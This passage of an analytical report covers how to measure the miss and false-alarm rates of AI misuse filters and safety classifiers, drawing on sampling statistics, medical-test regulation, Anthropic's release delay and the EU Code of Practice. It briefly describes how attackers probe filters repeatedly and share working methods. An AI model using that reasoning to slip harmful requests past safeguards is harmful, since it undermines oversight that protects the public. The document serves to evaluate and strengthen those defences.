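De Groot and colleagues describe a related problem, checking positive and negative results by different methods. In a study of a simple test for broken elbows, doctors planned to X-ray patients who tested positive and telephone those who tested negative about a week later. A telephone call can miss a fracture that an X-ray would show. By chance, 181 patients with negative results had X-rays anyway. When the researchers used these X-rays to correct the figures, the share of negative results that were right fell below their 97% target. A platform would make the same mistake if it had experts review flagged messages in full context but used a language model to skim the unflagged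 ones.

### Sampling unflagged messages at unequal rates

A random sample of unflagged messages wastes most of its labels on messages that are obviously harmless. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, calculated how many labels a platform would need to estimate the share of harmful messages among unflagged ones to within a fifth of its true value. If the share is 1%, it takes 9,508 labels. If it is 0.1%, it takes 95,941. (Wei and colleagues call this share the false negative rate, but it isn't the miss rate, which is a share of harmful messages. In the hypothetical example, the share is 0.05% and the miss rate is 71%.)

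The filter's own scores, or those of a second classifier, can direct the labels to where misses are likely. The auditor takes a large part of the high-scoring unflagged messages and a small part of the rest, and records both sampling rates. Each harmful message found then counts as one divided by its sampling rate:

estimated misses = sum of (1 / sampling rate) over the harmful messages found

The next table applies this to the hypothetical example. The auditor samples 1,000 of the 10,000 highest-scoring unflagged messages, so each harmful message in the sample counts as ten.

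| Unflagged messages labelled | Harmful messages found | Estimated sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 at random | 1 | 29% | 7% to 94% |
| 1,000 of the top 10,000 and 1,000 of the rest | 45 and 0 | 31% | 5% to 38% |
| 22,000 at random | 11 | 29% | 18% to 45% |
| 1,000 of the top 10,000 and 21,000 of the rest | 45 and 1 | 29% | 19% to 38% |

(For the split samples, the intervals add up the extremes for both groups, which makes them somewhat too wide.)

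With the same 2,000 labels, the split sample lowers the upper end of the interval for the share of harmful messages caught from 94% to 38%. This shows that the filter misses most harmful messages, which the random sample couldn't show. The lower end doesn't improve, because 989,000 messages are outside the top group, and finding no harmful messages in a sample of 1,000 of them can't rule out a few thousand misses. Raising the lower end takes many more labels from the low-scoring group, unless the auditor is willing to assume that the scores leave almost no harmful messages there.

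Some published intervals omit this risk. The usual formula estimates each group's uncertainty from the variation among its labels. If none of the checked messages in a group are harmful, the labels don't vary, so the group adds nothing to the width of the interval, however few messages were checked.

The method works even if the scores are inaccurate. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise, but weighting by known sampling rates keeps it right on average. Wei and colleagues tested the method on 1.7 million news comments, using a keyword filter that was nearly 95% accurate but caught only a third of the toxic comments. They recommend dividing the unflagged comments into equal-sized groups by score, labelling a few from each, and then using the remaining labels on the groups where the first ones varied most. The best designs needed about half as many labels as random sampling.

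Wei and colleagues looked for personal attacks that moderators had left up on six Reddit forums, and estimated savings of 15% to 42%. They estimated the moderators' sensitivity at between 10% on r/politics and 84% on r/legaladvice. The sensitivity figures are upper limits, because the team counted every removed comment as a correctly removed attack. The intervals also appear too narrow. The one for r/legaladvice runs from 81% to 86% and is based on 400 labels, but by the paper's own calculation that precision would take about 5,000. With 400 labels, the interval should run from roughly 76% to 93%.

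Pinterest uses unequal sampling every day to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. Its system, described in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026), picks items with a probability proportional to their views multiplied by a risk score. In three policy areas, this put 6 to 11 times as many violating items into the sample as picking by views alone. In a simulation, it made the interval around the estimate about 46% narrower.

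Favouring high scores too strongly widens the interval. When Dobi and colleagues raised the risk score to the fourth power, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score. A violating item with a low score then had almost no chance of being sampled, but any that was sampled counted for an enormous number of others.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, combined both techniques by dividing items into groups and favouring suspicious items within each group. With 100 labels on a set of handwritten digits, the average squared error of their estimate was about a ninth of that from random sampling. On another set of digits, favouring suspicious items without forming groups worked better. They estimated overall error rates, but the principle also applies to misses. In *An AI-powered Tool for Central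 Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), which tested a classifier that finds paragraphs about wages, taking 60 paragraphs from each tenth of the score ranking reduced the spread of the sensitivity estimate from 0.034 to 0.014.

An auditor who samples classes at unequal rates must also weight the results to correct for it. Singh and colleagues checked about 111 flagged posts for each of nine labels and agreed with Bluesky on 83.7% of them, which they report as the service's precision. But Bluesky applied the label "porn" 7.4 million times and "rude" only 220,000 times, and they agreed with all of the "porn" labels they checked but only about half of the "rude" ones. Weighting the nine results by how often Bluesky used each label gives a precision of about 95%.

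Strong guarantees require large samples even with unequal sampling. The filter in the example correctly flagged 200 harmful messages, so to show that it catches at least 90% of all harmful messages, an auditor would have to show that it missed no more than 22. By the formula in *SemReuse*, the auditor would have to check a random sample of about 130,000 unflagged messages and find no harmful ones.

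### Labels that come from instructions

All these calculations depend on the reference labels being correct. Synthetic test sets often take their labels from the writing instructions, so a text counts as harmful if a model was asked to write a harmful text. If the model didn't comply and the classifier correctly marks the text as harmless, that result is counted as a miss.

Dietrich (2026), in *When Roles Fail*, studied a system in which three language models comment on political statements, one as a critical advocate, one as a balanced advocate and one as a charitable advocate. Another model, Mistral Large, then classified each comment by the role it reflected. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 150 comments in the charitable role. Mistral labelled 69 critical, 66 balanced and 15 charitable. If the assigned role is the reference standard, the classifier missed 90% of the charitable comments.

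Most of the evidence suggests that the role-playing failed, rather than the classifier. Claude's prompt said that a fact-check always overrode its other instructions, and many of the statements were doubtful. When Dietrich told Claude to look for a valid core even in a refuted statement, the same classifier labelled about 40% of the comments charitable. It gave that label to all 44 comments in which Claude had rated the statement's facts as plausible or better, and to none of the 71 in which Claude had rated them as distorted. When Mistral Large played the charitable advocate, the classifier labelled 96 of 144 comments charitable. The classifier can evidently recognise charitable texts, and Claude seems to have stopped writing them when the facts were against the statement. Dietrich came to the same conclusion after reading the comments.

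The classifier may still have made some of the errors. It might label any comment that admits a factual mistake as critical, even if the comment goes on to defend the speaker's intentions. Mistral's comments suggest it doesn't always do this, since it called 31% of them charitable even when the facts were rated as distorted. But Mistral was judging its own writing in that case, which may have helped.

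The classifier labelled 10% of the comments by Claude, the charitable advocate, as charitable, and 2% of the other two advocates' comments. These counts alone don't show how many of Claude's comments were truly charitable. If we take 2% as the false-alarm rate and correct for known errors, the share would be 8% if the classifier's sensitivity is 100%, 17% if it is 50%, and 100% if it is 10%. Dietrich had no independent human labels, so the classifier's miss rate on charitable texts is unknown. Two people who didn't know the assigned roles could measure it by labelling the 150 comments.

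The same check is worth making on synthetic harmful prompts. A model with safety training may write a mild prompt when a tester asks for a dangerous one. If the filter correctly allows that prompt, the result will look like a miss.

### Labelling mistakes and contested labels

Human labels contain mistakes too, and when harm is rare, a few of them can badly distort the measured miss rate while barely affecting the false-alarm rate. Suppose a filter truly misses 10% of harmful messages and flags 1% of harmless ones. The person who labels the test set recognises every harmful message but also labels one harmless message in 1,000 as harmful, regardless of whether the filter flags it.

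| Prevalence | Measured miss rate | Measured false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.1% | 1.0% |
| 1% | 18.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 54.5% | 1.0% |

At a prevalence of 0.1%, half of the messages labelled harmful are harmless. The filter correctly passes nearly all of those, and each one it passes counts as a miss. Dobi and colleagues make the same calculation for prevalence, so they design their labelling model's prompts mainly to avoid false alarms.

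The opposite mistake, labelling a harmful message harmless, distorts the measured miss rate less if it happens at random. If the labeller overlooked a random tenth of the harmful messages, the measured miss rate would still be 10%. But the labeller and the filter may well make mistakes on the same messages. If the labeller overlooks the same tenth that the filter misses, the measured miss rate is zero. The risk is greater when the labeller is a language model similar to the filter.

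False "harmful" labels take little work to correct because there are so few "harmful" labels to recheck. In the example with one harmful message among 2,000, the whole estimate depends on that message, so several people should read it. But rechecking only the apparent misses would favour the filter, because it could remove misses but not add any. The auditor should also have people who don't know what the filter decided recheck a random sample of the "harmless" labels.

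Rechecking won't resolve labels on which informed people disagree. Singh and colleagues' two main labellers disagreed on about 9% of posts. The labellers also saw replies without the surrounding conversation, which Bluesky's moderators may have seen. They agreed with 91% of Bluesky's flags on original posts but only 72% of its flags on replies, and some of the apparent false alarms may be cases in which the moderators knew more.

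In the random sample of 1,000 posts, a few such disputes would change the miss rate substantially. If ten of the 21 missed posts were really safe, the service would have caught 6 of 17 unsafe posts, and its miss rate would fall from 78% to 65%. If ten of the 973 safe posts were really unsafe, it would have caught 6 of 37, and its miss rate would rise to 84%. The measured false-alarm rate is zero in all three cases. An auditor can calculate the miss rate twice, counting disputed posts first as unsafe and then as safe, and publish both results with their intervals.

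## The case for separate error limits before deployment, and the objections

Before a company deploys a misuse filter, someone has to decide whether it is good enough and how strict to make it. The argument for measuring misses and false alarms separately before that decision has five premises:

1. A miss and a false alarm do different amounts of harm.
2. Nobody can work out both error rates from one blended score.
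3. In real classifiers, the two rates often differ a lot.
4. Testers can estimate both rates at a bearable cost.
5. Knowing the rates would change some decisions.

If these points hold, the developer should measure each error rate before deciding whether to deploy the filter. They don't show that each rate must stay below a fixed limit, which is a stronger demand. A company could measure a miss rate of 30% and still reasonably deploy the filter because of its other safeguards. Some objections that seem to be about measurement apply only to fixed limits.

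### What each error costs

A false alarm may make a biology student rephrase a question. A miss may help someone build a weapon. An operator can put both errors on one scale with the expected cost that Hu used, here with a separate cost for each error and p for the prevalence:

expected cost = p × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that one message in 10,000 is harmful. A strict filter misses 5% of harmful messages and flags 4% of harmless ones, while a lenient filter misses 20% and flags 0.5%. The strict filter has the lower expected cost if

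cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm > [(1 − p) / p] × (difference in false-alarm rates / difference in miss rates)

The right-hand side is 9,999 × 3.5 / 15, or about 2,300. The table gives the weighted total of errors per million messages, with each false alarm counted as one.

| A miss is as bad as | Strict filter | Lenient filter | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 false alarms | 40,200 | 6,000 | 5,000 |
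| 100 false alarms | 40,500 | 7,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 false alarms | 90,000 | 205,000 | 1,000,000 |

Each row has a different winner, although the error rates are the same throughout.

A critic might say that false alarms matter more than misses because they affect many more people. In the example, the strict filter stops 95 harmful messages and blocks about 40,000 harmless ones. The formula already includes this difference through the factor 1 − p, and false alarms make the strict filter the worst option in the first two rows, though not in the last, where a single miss may hurt a great many people. The objection is a good reason to measure the false-alarm rate precisely and to avoid judging a filter by its misses alone. It doesn't justify merging the two rates, which would hide the false alarms too.

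An average false-alarm rate can also hide whose messages are wrongly blocked. If biologists send 5% of all harmless messages and every false alarm falls on them, a false-alarm rate of 4% means the filter blocks 80% of their harmless messages. The FDA recommends that makers of medical tests report results for relevant subgroups as well as overall, and a filter's developer could likewise report results by profession.

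Unequal error rates may also be intended. Anthropic accepts many false alarms on biology because it considers a miss potentially catastrophic, and the case for separate limits doesn't require the two rates to be equal. But an operator that wants a certain balance needs both rates to check whether it has achieved it. Deliberately favoring one kind of error can also hide a weak classifier. A filter that misses 20% of harmful messages and flags 40% of harmless ones errs on the side of caution, as its operator may have wanted, but a better classifier would make fewer errors of both kinds.

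### What one score leaves out

A blended score doesn't determine a filter's miss rate or its false-alarm rate. If balanced accuracy is 80%, the two rates add up to 40%, so the miss rate could be anything from 0% to 40%.

Readers can recover the rates if they have enough other figures. Given the accuracy, the prevalence in the test set and the share of items that the filter flagged,

miss rate = (1 + p − accuracy − flagged share) / 2p

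For the filter in the first example, this is (1 + 0.01 − 0.9861 − 0.0159) / 0.02, or 40%. The premise therefore holds for a single score but not for every set of published figures. The developer also saves little work by leaving the two rates out, because anyone who has calculated accuracy on a labelled test set has already compared each label with the filter's answer and only has to count the errors in each class.

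Medical regulation offers a long-standing precedent for measuring both error rates before deployment. The FDA's guidance on applications that manufacturers submit before selling a test recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity together, each as a fraction and a percentage with a 95% confidence interval. In its worked example, a test detects 44 of 51 people with a condition, a sensitivity of 86.3% (interval 74.3% to 93.2%). It correctly gives a negative result for 168 of 169 people without the condition, a specificity of 99.4% (interval 96.7% to 99.9%). The test is right about 212 of the 220 people, or 96.4%, but that figure alone doesn't show that it missed about one in seven people with the condition.

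The FDA discourages manufacturers from using overall agreement on its own, because it can be high even when agreement on one class is very low. The warning covers studies that compare a new test with another fallible test instead of a reference standard, but the arithmetic is the same with a reference standard. The guidance is non-binding advice about how to report results, so it supports measuring each class separately but not setting fixed limits.

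Some of its other advice also applies to AI filters. When a test can return an unclear result, the FDA warns against discarding those results and suggests calculating both rates twice, counting unclear results first as positive and then as negative. For a guard with a "controversial" label, this would give two pairs of error rates instead of the higher of two F1 scores. The FDA also recommends testing the final version of a product under its final instructions. For a language model used as a filter, those instructions include the exact prompt, since swapping two answer letters reversed OLMo's errors on some benchmarks.

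Waibl and colleagues rejected blended scores for the further reason that the best compromise between detection, false alarms, delay and price depends on where the filter will run. They report the four separately. A filter that catches 95% of harmful prompts but takes three seconds and costs a dollar per call can't replace one that catches 90% in a tenth of a second for a tenth of a cent. Some choices between filters therefore require knowing delay and price as well as the two error rates.

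The evidence that the two rates often differ a lot (the third premise) comes from direct tests of safety classifiers, such as Hu's, not from the stance results.

### Enough samples in each class

A small team can roughly estimate both rates. Waibl and two colleagues built a benchmark that, for most kinds of harm, combines 30 prompts they wrote, 40 from existing datasets and 30 generated by a language model. Two of them approved every prompt. A set of 100 prompts is enough to tell a miss rate of 5% from one of 40%. Showing that a filter misses fewer than 1% of harmful messages takes several hundred harmful examples, and they have to resemble those the filter will receive.

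The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1107* (2022), which covers medical tests, shows that a regulator can require separate sample sizes and limits for each class. The table gives the minimum numbers for four kinds of test.

| Test | Positive samples | Must detect | Negative samples | Must clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV antibodies, standard | 500 | All | 5,000 | At least 99.5% |
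| HIV antibodies, rapid | 500 | All | 1,000 | At least 99% |
| Covid-19 antigens, laboratory | 100 | More than 85% | 300 | More than 99% |
| Covid-19 antigens, rapid | 100 | More than 80% | 300 | More than 98% |

An HIV test that detects all 500 positive samples could still have a miss rate of up to 0.6%. The standard version may raise 25 false alarms among the 5,000 blood donors. Manufacturers must also test at least 200 samples from hospital patients and at least 100 that are likely to confuse the test, such as blood from people with related infections. The regulation sets no percentage for these samples but requires manufacturers to identify any limitations. A developer could likewise report results for harmless prompts that sound dangerous separately from those for ordinary traffic, so that they don't distort the main false-alarm rate.

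Testers may have no clear place to stop dividing the positive class. A filter can fail on one kind of harm, in one language or against one disguise, and each combination needs its own sample. The jailbreak test set of Waibl and colleagues covers ten kinds of harm and 13 techniques for disguising a request, or 130 combinations. It has 6,406 prompts, but only about 12 harmful prompts per combination for five of the techniques. Even if a filter caught all 12, a true miss rate as high as 22% would be plausible. Showing that every combination has a miss rate below 5% would take at least 7,670 harmful prompts, and doing so in 20 languages would take more than 150,000.

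The regulation on medical tests deals with this by requiring fewer samples for small subclasses. Manufacturers must test at least three samples of every available subtype of HIV-1, the more common of the two HIV viruses. Even if a test detects all three, its miss rate for that subtype could plausibly be as high as 63%. But three samples can still catch a gross failure. A test that misses half of a subtype has an 88% chance of missing at least one of the three, while a test that misses a tenth has only a 27% chance. For hepatitis C, the regulation requires more than 20 samples for each of four genotypes and more than five for each of two others.

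An AI developer could follow the same pattern and test thoroughly only where a miss would be worst. Three of the harm categories in the tests by Waibl and colleagues match risks that the EU singles out for the most capable AI models: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Showing a miss rate below 1% in each of the three would take about 900 harmful prompts in total, if the filter missed none. A handful of prompts from each remaining subclass would reveal whether the filter misses that subclass entirely.

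### When the figures change a decision

A measurement is worth making only if some possible result would change the choice. Suppose a developer knows the false-alarm rates of the strict and lenient filters but not their miss rates. If a miss is as bad as 10,000 false alarms, the strict filter is better as long as its miss rate is at least 3.5 percentage points lower. The developer can't be sure of that without a test, so a test could change which filter they choose.

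If a miss is only as bad as 100 false alarms, the strict filter's miss rate would have to be 350 percentage points lower than the lenient filter's, which is impossible. The false-alarm rates alone therefore rule out the strict filter, and carefully comparing the two miss rates would waste money. The developer still has to decide whether to run the lenient filter at all, which is worthwhile if it catches more than half of the harmful messages. If it catches 80%, a sample of 50 harmful messages would probably be enough to show this.

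So the fifth premise holds for some decisions and fails for others. The test must be more precise when the error rates are closer to the point where the decision would change. An afternoon of checking may be enough for a hobby forum's spam filter. A filter meant to stop people from using a model to develop biological weapons needs far more, because a difference of one or two percentage points in its miss rate could change the decision to release the model.

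### The filter and the rest of the system

A filter is rarely the only safeguard. The model may refuse a harmful request that the filter lets through, and the company may later suspend the user's account. Someone could therefore object that the filter's miss rate hardly matters compared with the number of harmful requests that get past every safeguard.

The objection is right about which error should decide a release, but multiplying the miss rates is not enough to calculate that error. Suppose the model refuses 90% of harmful requests and the filter misses 20%. If the failures were independent, 2% of harmful requests would get through. Now suppose the filter misses 15% of the requests that the model would refuse and 65% of those that it would answer. The filter's overall miss rate is still 20%, but 6.5% of harmful requests get through, more than three times as many. The second case is more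 realistic, because Karne found that monitors tend to catch fewer of the requests that a model would answer.

Extra layers also add false alarms. If the model wrongly refuses 2% of harmless requests and the filter wrongly blocks 1%, they can reject up to 3% between them. The whole system therefore has its own miss rate and false-alarm rate, and a developer should measure both. The filter's separate rates are still useful for fixing it, and essential if a customer can use the model with one of the layers switched off.

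Medical regulation can set requirements for each stage of a testing procedure as well as for the whole. A positive result on a first HIV test normally leads to a confirmatory test, so a false alarm at the first stage rarely ends in a wrong diagnosis. The European Commission's regulation still sets limits for both stages. The first test must detect all 500 positive samples. The confirmatory test may return "indeterminate" for a positive sample but never "negative", and it must produce no false alarms among 200 blood donors. For tests that look for the virus's genetic material, manufacturers must also run the complete procedure on at least 100 weakly positive samples and get the right result for at least 99% of them. The regulation calls the share of failures in this run the "whole system failure rate".

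### From measurement to fixed limits

A limit on one error rate achieves little, since an operator can always meet it by moving the threshold. Limits on both rates require a minimum level of discrimination, because no threshold lets a weaker classifier meet both. WHO's *TPP*, a target product profile for Covid-19 tests used where laboratory results are unavailable or too slow, sets a minimum sensitivity of 80% and a minimum specificity of 97%. Meeting both limits requires a separation of about 2.7 in the signal-detection model. The preferred version of the test, with a sensitivity of at least 90%, requires about 3.2.

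The medical limits vary widely. The EU tolerates no misses among 500 HIV samples but lets a rapid Covid-19 test miss almost a fifth of cases. A likely reason is that a missed HIV infection can reach a patient through donated blood, while the alternative to a rapid Covid-19 test is often a result that comes too late to be useful. A British profile, *Target product profile in vitro diagnostic IVD self tests*, ties the limits to the purpose of the test. A test meant to confirm infection needs high specificity where few people are infected, while one meant to rule infection out needs very high sensitivity. AI developers can set limits in the same way, though not with the same numbers.

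Van Calster and colleagues object that decision theory gives no basis for fixed minimums, and the table of costs shows how one can backfire. Suppose a regulator requires every filter to miss at most 10% of harmful messages, a limit that only the strict filter meets. If a miss is as bad as 10,000 false alarms, the rule cuts the expected cost by more than half. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the rule raises the expected cost from 7,000 to 40,500, and the operator would do better with no filter. A limit that makes sense for a model that can help design a pathogen may be too strict for a recipe assistant.

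The best argument for fixed limits is that people rarely know the numbers that the cost formula requires. Nobody can say to within a factor of ten how bad it is to miss one request for help with a biological weapon, or how common such requests are. A developer who has already seen the test results and wants to release a product can easily choose values that justify the release. Setting the limit before the test removes that temptation. This argument is persuasive where even the lowest plausible estimate of the harm from a miss would justify a strict filter, but weak where only the higher estimates would.

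Limits can also allow exceptions. The European Commission lets manufacturers depart from its specifications for medical tests if they can show that their own solution is at least as safe and performs at least as well. An AI developer whose filter fails a limit might similarly show that its other safeguards keep misuse just as rare.

Whoever sets a limit also has to say whether it applies to the estimate or to the worse end of its confidence interval. A rapid Covid-19 test that detects 81 of 100 positive samples meets the EU's 80% minimum, although its true sensitivity could be as low as 72%. For severe misuse, the cautious choice is to require the highest plausible miss rate to be below the limit. This also gives the developer a reason to collect more harmful examples, since a larger sample narrows the interval.

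### Attackers who adapt

Unlike diseases, people who misuse AI try to escape detection. They can probe a filter until something works and then share the method. Viruses can't study a test, but they do mutate, so the contrast isn't complete. The European Commission's regulation requires makers of Covid-19 tests to take genetic variants into account, and those whose tests look for the virus's genetic material must keep checking their designs against databases of new sequences.

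A filter's miss rate understates the chance that someone who keeps trying will get a harmful message through. If a filter misses 5% of harmful messages and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. With a miss rate of 1%, the chance is 18%. The protection a filter offers therefore also depends on what the operator does after a flag. If the operator suspends an account after the first flag, the attacker needs a new account to try again.

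A developer can allow for this by counting attackers instead of messages. It could hire skilled testers, give each a fixed amount of time and record how many obtain dangerous help. The share who succeed is still a miss rate, which the developer can compare with the share of ordinary users the system blocks. A fixed set of prompts is a less demanding test. Waibl and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that a program has optimised against a particular model, so their detection rates don't show how well a filter would handle someone who adapts to it.

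Attackers adapt to a filter once it is deployed, so a low miss rate measured beforehand may not last. A filter that misses 1% of known attacks may do much worse a month later. A high miss rate is still enough to reject a filter, because one that misses 40% of known attacks is unlikely to do better against new ones. The false-alarm rate should be more stable, since ordinary users have no reason to trigger alarms. The objection therefore applies to limits that a filter has to meet only once, and it is a reason to repeat the test.

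### A release on hold

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that the risk of someone misusing an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and on how the developer tests them. The essay reports a decision that turned on such tests. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the passage. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". (The essay also announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. Amodei said that no specific incident lay behind the delay, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety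 concerns*.)

The decision supports the premise that knowing how well a filter works can change what a company does. But the quoted explanation doesn't specify an error rate, and a classifier can fall short of a standard by missing too much, blocking too much or both. Misses are the more likely problem, because the passage links the standard to the models' capabilities, and a more capable model can do more damage when a harmful request gets through. If a miss becomes ten times as harmful and harmful requests stay equally common, the miss rate must fall to a tenth of its old value to keep the expected harm from misses the same.

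Signal detection theory may explain why a company in this position might wait instead of making its current classifier stricter. Suppose a classifier with a separation of 4 misses 2% of harmful requests and flags 2.6% of harmless ones. Lowering its threshold until it misses only 0.2% would raise the false-alarm rate to 13%. To reach 0.2% without more false alarms, the company would need a classifier with a separation of about 4.8. Verifying the lower miss rate would also take about 1,500 harmful test requests with no misses, instead of about 150.

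To decide when the classifiers are ready, Anthropic would need at least these figures:

- the miss rate of all its safeguards together for each severe kind of misuse, with an interval, including attacks by testers who have had time to adapt
- the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic, and separately among the people most likely to trigger the classifiers, such as biologists and security researchers
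- both rates for the old and the new classifiers on the same items, at the thresholds that Anthropic plans to use
- the highest miss rate and false-alarm rate that it would accept, which it should write down before it sees the results

It would also need an estimate of the harm from delay. Holding a model back is the right choice if, at every available threshold, the expected harm from errors exceeds the benefit of releasing it now.

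Amodei also wants governments to be able to stop a release. Ortutay reports that he proposes barring developers from training or releasing models above a certain level of capability unless safety and security have improved to match. For misuse filters, this would amount to an error limit that tightens as models become more capable. To apply it, a regulator would have to decide which error rate must improve and by how much. If improvement meant a higher accuracy or F1 score, a developer could comply by reducing false alarms while the filter missed as much misuse as before.

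As Hu noted, publishing detailed miss rates could help people evade the classifiers, but a company can still measure them without publishing them. An overall miss rate also reveals much less, because it doesn't show which requests get through. The details could go to outside evaluators, and Amodei's proposals include mandatory testing by government agencies or by organisations that they license. But if the figures stay secret, customers can't use them to compare filters, and the public has to trust whoever has seen them.

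### What the EU Code of Practice asks

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a chapter on safety and security for developers of the most capable models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the Code is voluntary and that developers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission could enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models from August 2, 2026, and its powers include recalling a model.

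Each company that signs the Code must write a framework that describes and justifies its criteria for acceptable risk and the safeguards it would need at each level of risk. It must carry out a full assessment before it puts a model on the market. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the risk again. The company must confirm the framework, and so commit to its criteria, at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. Those criteria could include a limit for each of a filter's error rates.

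Several passages of the Code are hard to put into practice without both error rates. Signatories recognise the importance of continuously assessing how effective their safeguards are, which for a filter means estimating how much misuse it misses. They also recognise the value of methods that reduce biological risks without unduly reducing a model's usefulness for biomedicine. Checking whether a filter does this requires knowing how often it blocks legitimate biomedical requests. For example, a filter that blocked every question about viruses would have a low miss rate but would make the model useless for legitimate questions about them.

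The Code allows for the objections about layers and wasted effort. Signatories accept that an assessment should cover the surrounding system and other software, as far as they can foresee them, because these affect how well the safeguards work. They also accept that scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk, which fits the finding that measuring a miss rate precisely is worth the effort only when the result could change a decision.

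The Code allows companies to keep some information from the public. They must give the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, unredacted access to their frameworks, and EU law protects the confidential information they submit. Before release, they also send the office a report covering their safeguards and any external evaluations. Companies could therefore give the regulator detailed miss rates without revealing them to attackers.

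The Code also requires a company to review its framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate, for example because safeguards have become, or are likely to become, materially less effective. A misuse filter can become less effective while the number of flags stays steady, so the company would need to estimate the miss rate again and compare it with the estimate from before release.
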